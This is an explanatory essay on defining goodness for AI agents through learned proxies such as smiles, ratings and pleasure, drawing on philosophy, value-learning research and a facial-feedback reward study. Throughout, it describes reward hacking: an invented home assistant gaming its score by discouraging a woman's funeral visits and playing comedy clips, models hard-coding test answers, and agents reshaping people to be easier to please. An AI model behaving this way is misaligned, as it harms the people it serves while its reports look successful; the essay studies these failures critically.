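# Defining value for artificial agents through learned proxies for goodness, and how such proxies are gamed

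## What it means to define value through a learned proxy

A learned proxy for goodness is a score that stands in for how good a situation is. Designers of artificial agents use one when they cannot define goodness, or don't trust their definition. They take things that usually accompany a good situation, such as pleasure, a smile, a favourable rating or sound sleep, and have a program learn from examples how these relate to situations that people consider good. The agent then chooses the actions it expects to raise the score. Such proposals had appeared by the early 2000s, and developers now train large language models on scores built partly from human ratings. An agent can often raise such a score without making anything better, and sometimes in ways that make things worse.

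### An invented home assistant

Suppose a company builds a home assistant for an elderly woman who lives alone, and wants it to make her days good. The assistant can talk to her, play music, order food, phone her daughter and adjust the lights. It relies on three measurements. A camera with a smile detector reports the share of her waking time she spends smiling, each evening she rates the day from 0 to 10, and a mattress sensor records how many hours she sleeps.

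The assistant is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on some objective. The *objective* is whatever the agent has to make as large as possible. What the company cares about is *true value*: how good her days really are, which no sensor measures. The smile, the rating and the sleep record are *signals*, observable things that tend to accompany good days. A *proxy* is the score that the company computes from the signals and has the agent maximise in place of true value. The crudest one puts each signal on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the average:

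proxy = (share of time smiling + rating/10 + hours slept/8) / 3

with sleep beyond eight hours counting as eight. A day with smiles for a tenth of the time, a rating of 7 and six hours of sleep scores (0.10 + 0.70 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.52.

In *reinforcement learning*, where an agent improves by trial and error, a *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. The company could use the formula above as its reward function. It could instead have nurses watch recordings of pairs of days and pick the better day in each pair, then train a neural network to predict their choices. The trained network would be a *reward model*, a reward function learned from data.

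A *value function* is the learned estimate of how much reward to expect from a given state onwards, so it can favour an action that lowers today's reward. A tiring physiotherapy session may lower today's score by 0.10 and raise every later day's score by 0.02. If the agent weights each day at nine tenths of the day before, the later gains total 0.02 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.18, which outweighs the 0.10 lost today. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For example, it might suggest a walk if the person slept more than six hours and it is dry outside.

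In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose an agent whose reward function is a neural network. When a user asks for help with fitness, the network combines heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken into one number, and the user's reports of satisfaction then adjust the network. Silver and Sutton want measured signals because experts who judge advice before anyone has acted on it cannot reward a strategy whose value they don't recognise, whereas heart rate reflects the effect of following the advice. They expect a small amount of user feedback to correct a badly chosen combination of signals, but leave open whether it would be enough when the agent is optimising hard.

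### Writing the good down

The older way to tell a machine what is good is to give it fixed axioms or rules, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself where the first two laws allow. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, rejected this approach in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002). He argued that any system of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts that somebody intelligent has to resolve. He thought the laws would be no safeguard if machines judged their own cases, and that the cases would be too complex for people to judge. He compared such laws to expert systems, programs that engineers build from hand-written rules, and held that both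 fail because no fixed set of rules covers the real world.

His alternative was to specify what the machine finds rewarding and let it learn how to behave. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as their innate emotions, so that happy people would reinforce a behaviour and unhappy people would discourage it. Hibbard already recognised that a machine maximising average happiness could learn behaviours that cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person individually, as a mother does her children. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he conceded that an agent built on the first version of his proposal, from 2001, might also alter people so that they express more happiness.

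The 2002 argument is stronger against rules meant as a complete guide to conduct than against rules meant only as limits. A short list of prohibitions can keep a machine out of the medicine cabinet without describing the world. And a recogniser that designers train once and then hard-wire is also a fixed rule, though nobody wrote it and few people could read it. The argument still supports the narrower claim that someone or something has to judge the cases the rule-writers didn't foresee, and that a machine would probably have to learn how to do so.

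Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask what would happen if something enforced a written moral theory exactly. They imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore, that can reshape anything, takes its instructions literally, and demands a moral theory to enforce throughout the universe. If the theory is that pleasure is good, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running the most pleasant experience in an endless loop. If the theory is that suffering is bad, it painlessly kills everyone. If the theory is that human desires should be satisfied, the genie has to deal with people whose desires are inconsistent and often conflict with those of others. The easiest solution is to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

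Rules do no better in their account. A rule outside the machine's goals is an obstacle to them, and a capable enough machine deletes it or builds a second machine without it. A rule inside the goals, such as a ban on harming humans, needs a definition of harm. Defining harm as pain in the nervous system raises the same difficulties as pleasure did.

Muehlhauser and Helm call these thought experiments intuition pumps. They grant that they cannot show that every moral theory misfires, and they list more than a dozen that they leave unexamined. Their argument still holds as a point about training, which strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the system could explain what its designers had in mind. It applies to a learned score as much as to a written axiom, even though the genie's literalness may look dated now that language models read ordinary requests with a fair amount of common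 sense.

### Getting the numbers from evidence

Hibbard points out in his 2014 book that a score can express a set of rules, by giving each course of events a value according to how many rules the agent breaks and how badly. A score can also settle conflicts that the rules leave open. In his example, a robot police officer sees a hitman aim at a victim, and somebody may be harmed whatever the robot does. Hibbard assigns a value to each of nine outcomes, in which the hitman and the victim each end up dead, wounded or unhurt. The outcome where nobody is shot is worth 1.0, a dead hitman and an unhurt victim are worth 0.8, and the reverse is worth 0.2. The robot multiplies each value by the probability of its outcome and adds up the results. Shooting at the hitman scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, so the robot shoots.

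The arithmetic is easy once the table exists. Hibbard filled in the 0.8 and the 0.2 by hand, but nobody has such a table for most of life. The choice between axioms and learned correlates is about where such numbers come from.

Some evidence suggests that people could not accurately define what they value if asked. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, had them point to the more attractive one, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Sometimes the researchers swapped the photographs by sleight of hand. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

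Hibbard cites the same experiment in support of learning human values statistically. He compares this to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of actual usage did better than programs based on linguists' rules, which failed on special cases. Muehlhauser and Helm instead reject learning ethics from cases, hold that a goal system must be explicit to be safe, and recommend working out what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have. The experiment doesn't settle which approach is better. It counts against asking people to write axioms, but the ratings and comparisons that a learner would use come from the same people. Hibbard also admits that his approach is circular, because learning human values accurately takes a powerful system, and a powerful system needs those values before anyone can safely let it act.

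### Where a correlate stops holding

Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons for distrusting values learned from cases. First, the learner may learn a coincidental pattern in its examples. In an often-repeated but unverified story, an army network meant to spot tanks learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead. Second, a very capable machine will create circumstances unlike any it trained on.

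Their second reason describes the basic difficulty with every learned proxy. A correlate is reliable in the situations where people observed it. But an optimiser searches all the situations it can bring about for the highest score, which favours situations where the score no longer matches true value.

In the home assistant's case, suppose the woman goes to an old friend's funeral. She smiles for only 2% of the time, rates the day 4 out of 10 and sleeps five hours, but she would not have wanted to miss it. The day scores about 0.35. This error is harmless as long as the assistant only keeps records. If it acts to raise the score, it talks her out of funerals, plays comedy clips all afternoon, asks for the rating just after dessert, and discourages the long evening telephone calls that keep her awake. She then smiles for 40% of the time, rates the day 8 and sleeps eight hours. The day scores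 about 0.73, although she has not spoken to a friend all week. Every sensor worked, and she gave her rating honestly. Smiles used to be a fair sign of a good day because they came mostly from company, but now the assistant produces them with comedy clips.

Economists and auditors know this pattern as *Goodhart's law*. In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A car dealer who pays staff by the number of cars sold will sell more cars, some of them at a loss. The adage doesn't specify how far a given measure can be optimized before it stops being a good one, and working that out takes mathematics.

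*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a faulty proxy for trained models as one that fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. By this definition, a score can be wrong by any amount and do no damage as long as it ranks better outcomes above worse ones. The formula that ranks the comedy day above the funeral fails this test. According to the survey, high scores typically go with better output early in training. Later, the model reaches kinds of output far from those on which the score was built, where superficial marks of quality dominate. Good early results are therefore weak evidence about what further optimisation will do.

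*Gaming* a proxy means raising its score while true value falls or fails to rise. The technical literature calls this *reward hacking*. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) collects examples: an agent in a racing game that spun in circles collecting points and never finished the race, recommendation systems that promote emotionally extreme content because it increases engagement, and language models that hard-code answers to pass the tests on a programming task.

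Programming is a convenient case because researchers can keep a better measure in reserve. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a proxy set of tests scores the model's code during training, and a "gold" set, which training never uses, measures the intended objective. A solution counts as a hack when its proxy score is at or above one threshold and its gold score is at or below another. For example, a sorting program that only returns stored answers to the proxy tests would count. Somebody could presumably write code to fool the gold tests too, but they give researchers something to compare the proxy against, and no such test exists for whether an old woman's days are good.

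Defining goodness for her assistant therefore takes more than picking a formula. The designers have to choose the signals and have the agent learn from them which days are good. They have to keep it uncertain about the answer, for instance by having it weigh many possible sets of values by their likelihood, an approach that LessWrong's *Value Learning* traces to work by Daniel Dewey in 2011. They have to extend what it has learned to situations nobody has lived through, and calculate how far it can raise the score before the score diverges from true value. They then have to protect the signals and the woman herself from the agent, which could raise its score by acting on either, limit how hard it optimises, and test whether it is still gaming the score.

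## Deciding what pleasure is to the good: its definition, a pointer to it or evidence of it

Before the company can choose sensors for its home assistant, it has to decide how pleasure relates to a good day. "A good day" might simply mean a pleasant one. Pleasure might instead be a pointer that the agent uses to find out what "good" refers to. Or it might be evidence that a day was good, which other evidence can overrule. Consider the day when comedy clips keep the woman laughing and she speaks to no one. If pleasure defines the good, the assistant has succeeded. If pleasure is a pointer, the assistant has to find out what used to make her laugh, and the clips don't count. If pleasure is evidence, the assistant also has to consider what else it knows about the day.

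### Pleasure as the definition

*Hedonism* is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. On this view, friendship and health are good only because of the pleasure they bring. Hedonism simplifies the designer's task, since the agent only has to learn what produces pleasure and how to measure it. But it is the kind of axiom that learned proxies were meant to replace. If it is wrong, more data won't correct it, because the agent will interpret all data as evidence about pleasure.

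The best-known test of such definitions comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that whatever definition of "good" somebody offers, people can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that if "good" meant "pleasure", "Pleasure is good" would amount to "Pleasure is pleasure", and anyone who asserts it means more than that. Moore applied the same test to a subtler definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. He granted that everything we desire to desire may in fact be good, but concluded that these are two separate notions because we understand what it would mean to doubt it.

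Many philosophers reply that two expressions can differ in meaning and still name the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. It once made sense to ask whether water was H2O, and chemists had to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* separates the claim that moral statements are synonymous with scientific ones from claims about what moral properties are. Moore's question is evidence against the synonymy claim. A hedonist can therefore give up "good means pleasure" and keep "goodness is pleasure", but then needs evidence that the two are identical, as the chemists did.

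In a 2016 book, the philosopher Sharon Rawlette defends pleasure as the definition of goodness. As Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a long essay against such views, reconstructs her argument, people first feel what hot baths and cookies have in common, then form a concept of that feeling, and this is their concept of goodness. Later they mistakenly apply it to things outside the mind, just as they take redness to be in the tomato. Rawlette therefore has to say that "this pleasure isn't good in any respect" is incoherent, although most people would say they understand it. Carlsmith objects that her whole case rests on this account of where the concept came from, and that knowing exactly how pleasure feels doesn't support that account. Someone who thinks that nothing matters can agree that pleasure feels good, as a description of the feeling, and still ask why anyone should promote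 it. Similarly, a company with a perfect pleasure meter would know how a person felt all day but not whether that was all that mattered.

The other famous test is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick asked whether they should plug in for life, and thought that many would refuse because they want to do things, not only experience doing them. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a cruder version, in which scientists offer to give a person maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life and to launch the person and the machine into deep space, where nobody can interfere. According to the essay, most people turn the offer down.

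In Carlsmith's version, someone is put in the machine against her will. Phoebe is a physicist on course for a Nobel Prize who loves her family and has signed a notarised refusal ever to enter such a machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convert to hedonism, drugs her, puts her in one and replaces her with an android, which her family never detects. She now has somewhat more pleasure than before, but she believes a false theory of physics and lives with a simulated family whose members have no minds.

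One reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* defends hedonism by doubting that people know whether they would use the machine. The reader cites the pull of the game World of Warcraft and predicts that if the machines were easy to get, the streets would be empty. That may be true, but giving in to a temptation doesn't make it good. The same reader suggests that brains check whether a pleasure has a real source to avoid getting lost in daydreams, so people who refuse the machine only want a kind of pleasure that depends on reality. This doesn't help with Phoebe, who believes that her surroundings are real and has the extra pleasure by stipulation.

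A better reply is that the horror people feel at Allan's conduct is a useful habit. Kidnapping people and overriding their decisions nearly always makes them miserable, so a hedonist would want everyone to recoil from it, and people still do so in the invented case where it does no harm. On this view, moral intuition is itself a learned proxy that fails in strange conditions. But the same objection applies to people's confidence in the value of pleasure, which also comes from ordinary life, where pleasure and the other things they care about mostly go together. Carlsmith leaves open whether such replies succeed, insisting only that the intuition seems to be about Phoebe's will and not her pleasure.

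*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* concludes that people desire more than pleasure, and that programming an AI to maximise pleasure therefore won't make it safe. Another reader rightly objected that hedonists needn't claim that people desire only pleasure. They can say that pleasure is good whether or not anyone wants it. But a company that builds that claim into an agent should expect the agent to treat the woman as Allan treated Phoebe once it can.

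### Pleasure as a pointer

A designer can deny that pleasure is the good and still use pleasure to find the good. The theory behind this idea comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), which starts with how scientific terms get their reference. On Boyd's account, a term refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include procedures for recognising easy cases, the passing down of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. People could talk about water for thousands of years without knowing its formula because water itself kept affecting what they said.

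Boyd thinks that "good" may work this way, and that it names a cluster of properties. He uses health as an example. No single feature makes a person healthy, but the features of health tend to occur together, either because each makes the others more likely or because the same underlying processes maintain them all. Medical research can settle some hard cases about who is healthier, sometimes contradicting first impressions. Other cases have no answer unless an artificial definition supplies one.

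In Boyd's account, goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. These probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic expression, and physical recreation. These goods support one another, and social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education support them too. An action is good to the extent that it helps bring about these goods or strengthens whatever holds them together. Which needs count is an empirical question, and Boyd thinks people learned some of the answers from history, for example from the first limited democracies.

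Boyd's theory is about the word "good", so applying it to a signal takes a further step. The designer treats the woman's pleasure as Boyd treats people's use of the word, and takes the target to be whatever has normally caused that pleasure. Before the assistant arrived, the cause was mostly company, with some music and gardening. The clips cause her laughter now, but they didn't help make it a sign of anything, so an agent that follows the pointer correctly won't count them as part of the target.

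The drawback is that the company has to say what "normally" covers, and the agent has to study one old woman as a social scientist would. The cluster also gives an optimiser a reason for restraint. Boyd says that human goods support one another when they are present "in balance or moderation", and compares this to designing a car, where economy, comfort and performance go together up to a point and then conflict. An assistant that maximised sleep, for example, would soon cut into the evening telephone calls.

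Boyd aims only to show that this kind of moral realism is defensible, and he admits that it depends on optimistic claims about people. If control over one's life and good health conflict as often as they support each other, the pointer may have no single target.

"Moral Realism", Railton's 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), takes a different naturalist route. Railton ties a person's good to what that person would want for themselves if they were fully informed. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. If he knew the facts, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. His craving is therefore a bad guide to his good, though feeling better after drinking water could teach him what he needed. A designer who followed this account would aim for what an informed person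 would choose instead of what has caused pleasure, but nobody can observe that choice either.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made the standard objection to this family of theories. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* lists David Brink, Boyd and Railton among their targets. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains the argument with a simple case in which people's praise and blame on Earth depend on whether an act maximises happiness. By the causal theory, "right" then refers to maximising happiness. On a second planet very like ours, praise and blame depend instead on Kant's categorical imperative, the test of whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. By the same theory, "right" there refers to passing Kant's test.

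*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a similar pair of communities, who use the word "good" in the same practical way and resent people who choose options that aren't good. Suppose an Earthling says it would be good to break a promise because more people would be happy, and a visitor from the other planet says it wouldn't. According to the causal theory, both speak truly because they are talking about different properties, so there is no disagreement between them. Most people who consider the case think the two disagree. If so, something other than what causes each community to use the word must determine what "good" means.

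Vayrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that the objection never applied to Boyd. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if using the word gives people a way of knowing about that property. Given this condition, Vayrynen argues, either the same property regulates both communities' use of "good", or the communities differ in ways that make it unclear whether they mean the same thing. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics of the objection who instead recommend accepting that the two speakers don't disagree, whatever our intuitions. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that the intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend the Moral Twin Earth argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) adds, with support from Boyd's text, that even if the communities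 don't disagree, both could still state truths that hold whatever anybody believes.

These replies may rescue Boyd's theory of language, but they help the company less. Suppose one customer has always been happiest when she managed alone, and another when her children made decisions for her. An assistant that traces each woman's pleasure to its usual causes will protect the first woman's independence and discourage the second's, even though both pointers may be accurate. If the second woman learned to be content with dependence because her family allowed her nothing else, the causal history can reveal this, but someone still has to judge that it matters.

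### Pleasure as evidence

If pleasure is only evidence of the good, its presence makes a state more likely to be good, but a person's refusal, a doctor's report or a later regret can outweigh it. The agent can weigh this evidence using probabilities. Phoebe's notarised form and the woman's wish to attend the funeral then count as evidence too, although neither is a pleasure.

The value of evidence also depends on how it was produced. If the woman smiles when her daughter visits, the smile is informative because she might not have smiled. If the assistant has spent the afternoon choosing clips until one made her smile, the smile reveals little about whether her day was good, because it would have appeared either way. An agent that knows it helped produce a signal should discount it. A hedonist agent has no reason to do so, because it values pleasure regardless of what caused it.

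The weakness of treating pleasure as evidence is that it leaves open what pleasure is evidence of. The company can avoid defining the good, but it still has to decide which other observations can outweigh pleasure and by how much, and those observations are also only signals. Eventually it has to trust a judgement that it can't check against anything better, perhaps the woman's own on reflection. Still, treating pleasure as evidence requires less certainty from the designer than treating it as a definition or a pointer. A company that thinks hedonism is probably true can give pleasure a heavy weight and remain open to correction.

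### Which pleasure the agent would maximise

Whichever role pleasure plays, the agent needs a number for it, and the everyday word covers several quantities that can change independently. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated *liking*, the enjoyment of a thing, from *wanting*, the motivation to get it. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* collects the findings. Researchers gauge liking in rats from their faces, since rats lick their lips at tastes they enjoy and gape at very strong salt. Wanting depends largely on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but liking does not. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as before. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people want amphetamine and cocaine, but not how much they enjoy them. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food and resist distractions,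 yet show no stronger signs of liking it.

Wanting can come before any liking. In one study, researchers deprived rats of salt for the first time in their lives, then gave them intensely salty doses, which the rats had only ever found unpleasant. Before the rats had ever enjoyed the salt, the researchers recorded the brain activity that goes with wanting.

An assistant that maximised wanting would look for things the woman can't leave alone. It might find a tablet game with unpredictable prizes, which she reaches for forty times a day but enjoys less each week. If the assistant maximised liking, it would drop the game and perhaps play songs that she loves but never thinks to ask for. Counts of clicks, requests and hours of use mostly track wanting, and they are the easiest data to collect. Brain recordings might not separate the two easily. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* quotes researchers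 who found single neurons that carried signals for liking, wanting and learning at different moments.

The essay treats these findings as confirmation that people desire more than pleasure. One of its readers pointed out that a pleasure machine could stimulate wanting as well as liking. This seems correct. The split between wanting and liking shows that a single pleasure score is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that anyone values travel or friendship for its own sake. If a designer adds wanting to the score, the agent can still raise the score by stimulating both brain processes.

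Pleasure at the time also differs from pleasure in memory. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues published *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, an experiment with 32 volunteers. In a short trial, each volunteer held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed it to 15°C, which still hurt but less. The order of the trials varied. The volunteers then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 picked the long one, although it involved the same pain as the short one plus another 30 seconds of milder pain.

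Suppose, for illustration, that the discomfort is 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute and then falls steadily to 6 over the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Added up second by second, the discomfort is 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 7 × 30 = 690 for the long one. Kahneman's explanation was that memory largely ignores duration and depends mostly on the worst moment and the last one. The average of those two is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long trial. An agent that minimises felt discomfort would therefore choose the short trial, while one that minimises remembered discomfort would choose the long one.

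The home assistant's formula mixes the two quantities. The share of time the woman spends smiling roughly records her day as it happens, while her evening rating comes from memory. To raise the rating, the assistant could add ten mildly uncomfortable minutes to the end of a painful physiotherapy session. She would feel more pain in total but remember the session as less unpleasant. Neither quantity is plainly the right one. The woman may live with the memory for longer than the session lasted, but ten of Kahneman's volunteers still chose the short trial.

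### Sotala's definition of human values

Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) uses pleasant and unpleasant feelings to define what people value, without making those feelings the goal. Sotala is defining human values, so he leaves open whether what people value is good.

He begins with the economists' definition of a preference as whatever determines a choice between options, which treats the person as a black box. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, but a record of choices shows only that the addict took the drug. In one psychological test, children receive the treats from whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and end up with two, even though they understand the rule. A model built on their choices would represent them as preferring fewer treats.

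Sotala's own definition starts from reward. Evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, but an animal can't observe how its actions affect that number, so it needs something it can feel. Sotala borrows a formal version from Singh and colleagues, which can be written like this:

best reward function = the r that maximises the average of F(h) over all environments e

Here h is the whole history that an animal with reward function r produces in environment e, and F measures how well that history served its reproduction. Evolution should favour reward functions close to the best one, so animals find rewarding what helped their ancestors reproduce. Reward is therefore a proxy for reproductive success, in the sense used in the previous section. Food and the absence of pain are obvious examples of what animals find rewarding, and curiosity and play can be others. Singh and colleagues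 simulated agents that could do nothing useful in the first half of their lives, and found that the best reward function rewarded them for practising simple skills that they would need later.

The brain then has to learn a value function, and because it can't store a separate estimate for every situation, it has to group them. Suppose an action in one situation brings a reward, and four other situations each lead there in one step. Sotala expects an animal to form a common concept for those four. As evidence, he cites DeepMind's 2015 game-playing agent, which played roughly as well as a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the agent's internal representations were close together for screens that looked different but had similar values, and far apart for screens that looked alike but had different values.

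Affect is the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience or thought. Sotala suggests that the value function is at least partly stored in the affect that concepts carry. Affect changes with current needs, as a value function should. For example, a rat finds salt disgusting when it has plenty but pleasant when it lacks salt. Affect also spreads from a situation to whatever leads up to it. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down invitations to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion where somebody might invite them. A reinforcement learner similarly passes the value of a state back to the states that come before it.

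Finally, some concepts keep their appeal after the original reward has gone. Sotala proposes that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards", and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. Other concepts stay instrumental and lose their appeal once they stop leading to the reward. For example, the woman may first have enjoyed calling her friend because the friend made her laugh. After fifty years she values the friendship itself, and would keep calling even if the friend became ill and dull.

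Under this definition, the affect attaches to the concept, so an agent that serves her values tries to protect the friendship rather than the pleasant feeling she gets from thinking of it. The definition also explains the funeral, because a miserable afternoon can fit a concept she cares about. It explains Phoebe's refusal too, because the affect attaches to her concepts of a real family and a true theory, and the machine provides neither.

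Because people can want things without liking them, Sotala has to choose between the two. He chooses liking because values that involve it seem closer to what people enjoy, whereas wanting alone seems closer to compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and he is right to be cautious, because a dying researcher who wants to finish a proof but takes no pleasure in it isn't obviously acting from compulsion.

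He then judges his definition by eight criteria, which he added after a reviewer asked for an evaluation. Four concern whether the definition is correct: it should be psychologically realistic, allow for differences between individuals, be testable, and fit existing theories. The rest concern its use to a machine that learns values. It should cover every kind of value, handle inner conflict and desires about desires, follow values as they change, and extend them to new circumstances. (Sotala's method for the last, simulating how a person would respond to an unfamiliar scenario, belongs to a later step.)

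The definition accounts for individual differences, since people who find different things rewarding will attach affect to different concepts. But Sotala admits that it is too vague to yield new predictions, which makes it hard to test. He also concedes that he hasn't examined the neuroscience in depth, and that the brain may contain several reinforcement learning systems whose interaction he doesn't describe. The definition relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that most moral judgements are quick feelings. Rival theories give reasoning a larger role, and correctly predicted that less emotional people would make more "utilitarian" judgements in moral dilemmas. Sotala says that his framework wouldn't have predicted this.

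For a designer, the most important gap in Sotala's account is inner conflict. He can represent an addict's wish to quit as bad feeling attached to the idea of being a user, but he can't fully explain why the addict keeps using. He suggests dividing the mind into parts that pursue short-term and long-term reward, but leaves this for later work. Until someone does that work, an agent with a complete map of the addict's concepts and feelings still couldn't determine which part to help.

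Sotala suggests that a person might settle such conflicts by thinking about a dilemma until one side feels right, which may weaken the intuitions on the losing side. The order in which people face dilemmas could then affect the values they end up with. He sees this as an opportunity for a machine to nudge someone towards whichever resulting values are easiest to satisfy, if that person would approve by their present values. Letting an optimiser do this is dangerous, because it could game its score by making people easier to please. The requirement for approval protects people only as far as the machine understands what they approve of.

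Sotala applies the same criteria to a 2015 proposal by Eren Sezener, in which a learner infers a person's reward function from their actions and favours simple programs. The method could in principle represent any value that a computer can. But Sotala doubts that this preference narrows the search enough, and sees no obvious way for the method to extend values as people would.

### How a concept comes to feel good

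Gordon Worley's *Values, Valence, and Alignment* explains values in terms of *valence*, the positive or negative sign of a feeling. It starts from a 2018 paper by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that valence represents value. On his view, to feel pleasure is to perceive something as good, somewhat as we sense at a glance how many dots are on a screen. Carruthers rejects the hedonic account, on which valence is value, and Worley sides with neither. He thinks Carruthers explains valence, a simple thing, in terms of a more complicated one, and suggests instead that the brain constructs values by combining many valence signals.

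In his model, a person perceives a state of the world, and each of many control systems in the brain responds with a number. The brain combines these into a single number, and the person prefers the states for which it is higher. With x for the state, H(x) for the state as the person perceives it and v for the response of each control system, this gives:

preference(x) = combination of v₁(H(x)), v₂(H(x)), …, vₙ(H(x))

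An artificial agent is aligned with the person if its ranking of states agrees with the person's. Worley prefers this approach to inferring values from behaviour because neuroscientists could in theory observe valence. He lists three limits of the model: nobody could rank every possible state of the world, the model describes a single moment although values change, and it doesn't say which values would be best. The whole proposal depends on future neuroscience confirming his account of valence.

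Another problem with the formula is that its numbers depend on the state as the person perceives it. If Phoebe's family in the machine looks real to her, H(x) and her score are the same as they would be at home. Sotala's definition avoids this if the agent checks whether her concept of a real family applies to the world. Worley also quotes evidence from Carruthers that expecting something to be good can make people experience it as good, so an assistant that praised every meal could raise the valence of bad cooking.

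Neither account explains in detail how the good feeling attaches to one concept rather than another. Some AI safety researchers who model the brain as a reinforcement learner propose that whatever thought is active when a reward arrives gets the credit. This rule explains why people grow fond of lucky clothes, which happened to be on their minds when something went well. The brain probably restricts the rule in some cases. Rats readily learn to link a sound with an electric shock and a taste with nausea, but they don't readily link a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock. An animal that feels sick also links the sickness to what it tasted hours ago rather than a moment ago.

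In this picture, the feeling spreads from a goal to the steps that lead there, until people like the steps without remembering why. The brain doesn't label which is which, so the feeling alone wouldn't show Sotala's distinction between things valued for their own sake and things valued as means. An agent could only find it by removing the payoff and checking whether the appeal remained. Suppose the woman brightens every Thursday at the thought of walking to the pharmacy. She may like the walk, the pharmacist's conversation, or only the relief of having her pills. An assistant that reads only her affect can't tell whether it should have the medicine delivered.

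## Choosing an observable signal: faces, judgements and measurements

The assistant can't observe the woman's affect, so it has to rely on something that a camera, another person or an instrument can record. Researchers have built rewards from several such records, and each fails in a different way.

### Faces and brain signals

Hibbard wanted machines to start by recognising happiness in faces and voices, and small systems of this kind now exist. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a program could infer a reward function from the faces of people who weren't trying to teach it. Seventeen volunteers watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The volunteers' pay rose with the taxi's score,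 so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the video. A neural network learned to predict from a few moments of this data whether the taxi had just gained 6, lost 1 or lost 5. The data for each event extended shortly past it, because reactions often come late. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could try it on other tasks.

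An agent can use these predictions to learn which objects are worth driving into. Three kinds of object have six possible orders from best to worst. The agent starts with the six orders equally likely and updates them after each event:

P(order | event, reaction) ∝ P(event | reaction, order) × P(order)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". If a viewer winces when the taxi hits a blue object, the rankings that put blue last become more probable. The agent then acts on the most probable ranking.

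This worked better than chance. When ten new people watched a taxi that learned from their faces as it drove, it outperformed a taxi driving at random in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it finished by giving the most weight to orderings of the objects that lead to the best driving. Cui and colleagues also used the network to rank eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish, averaging over the viewers' faces. The ranking's correlation with the true one was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People found the task hard too. Six of the researchers tried to guess the order of the objects by watching the taxi volunteers' faces. Five did better than chance on average, but only one result was statistically significant.

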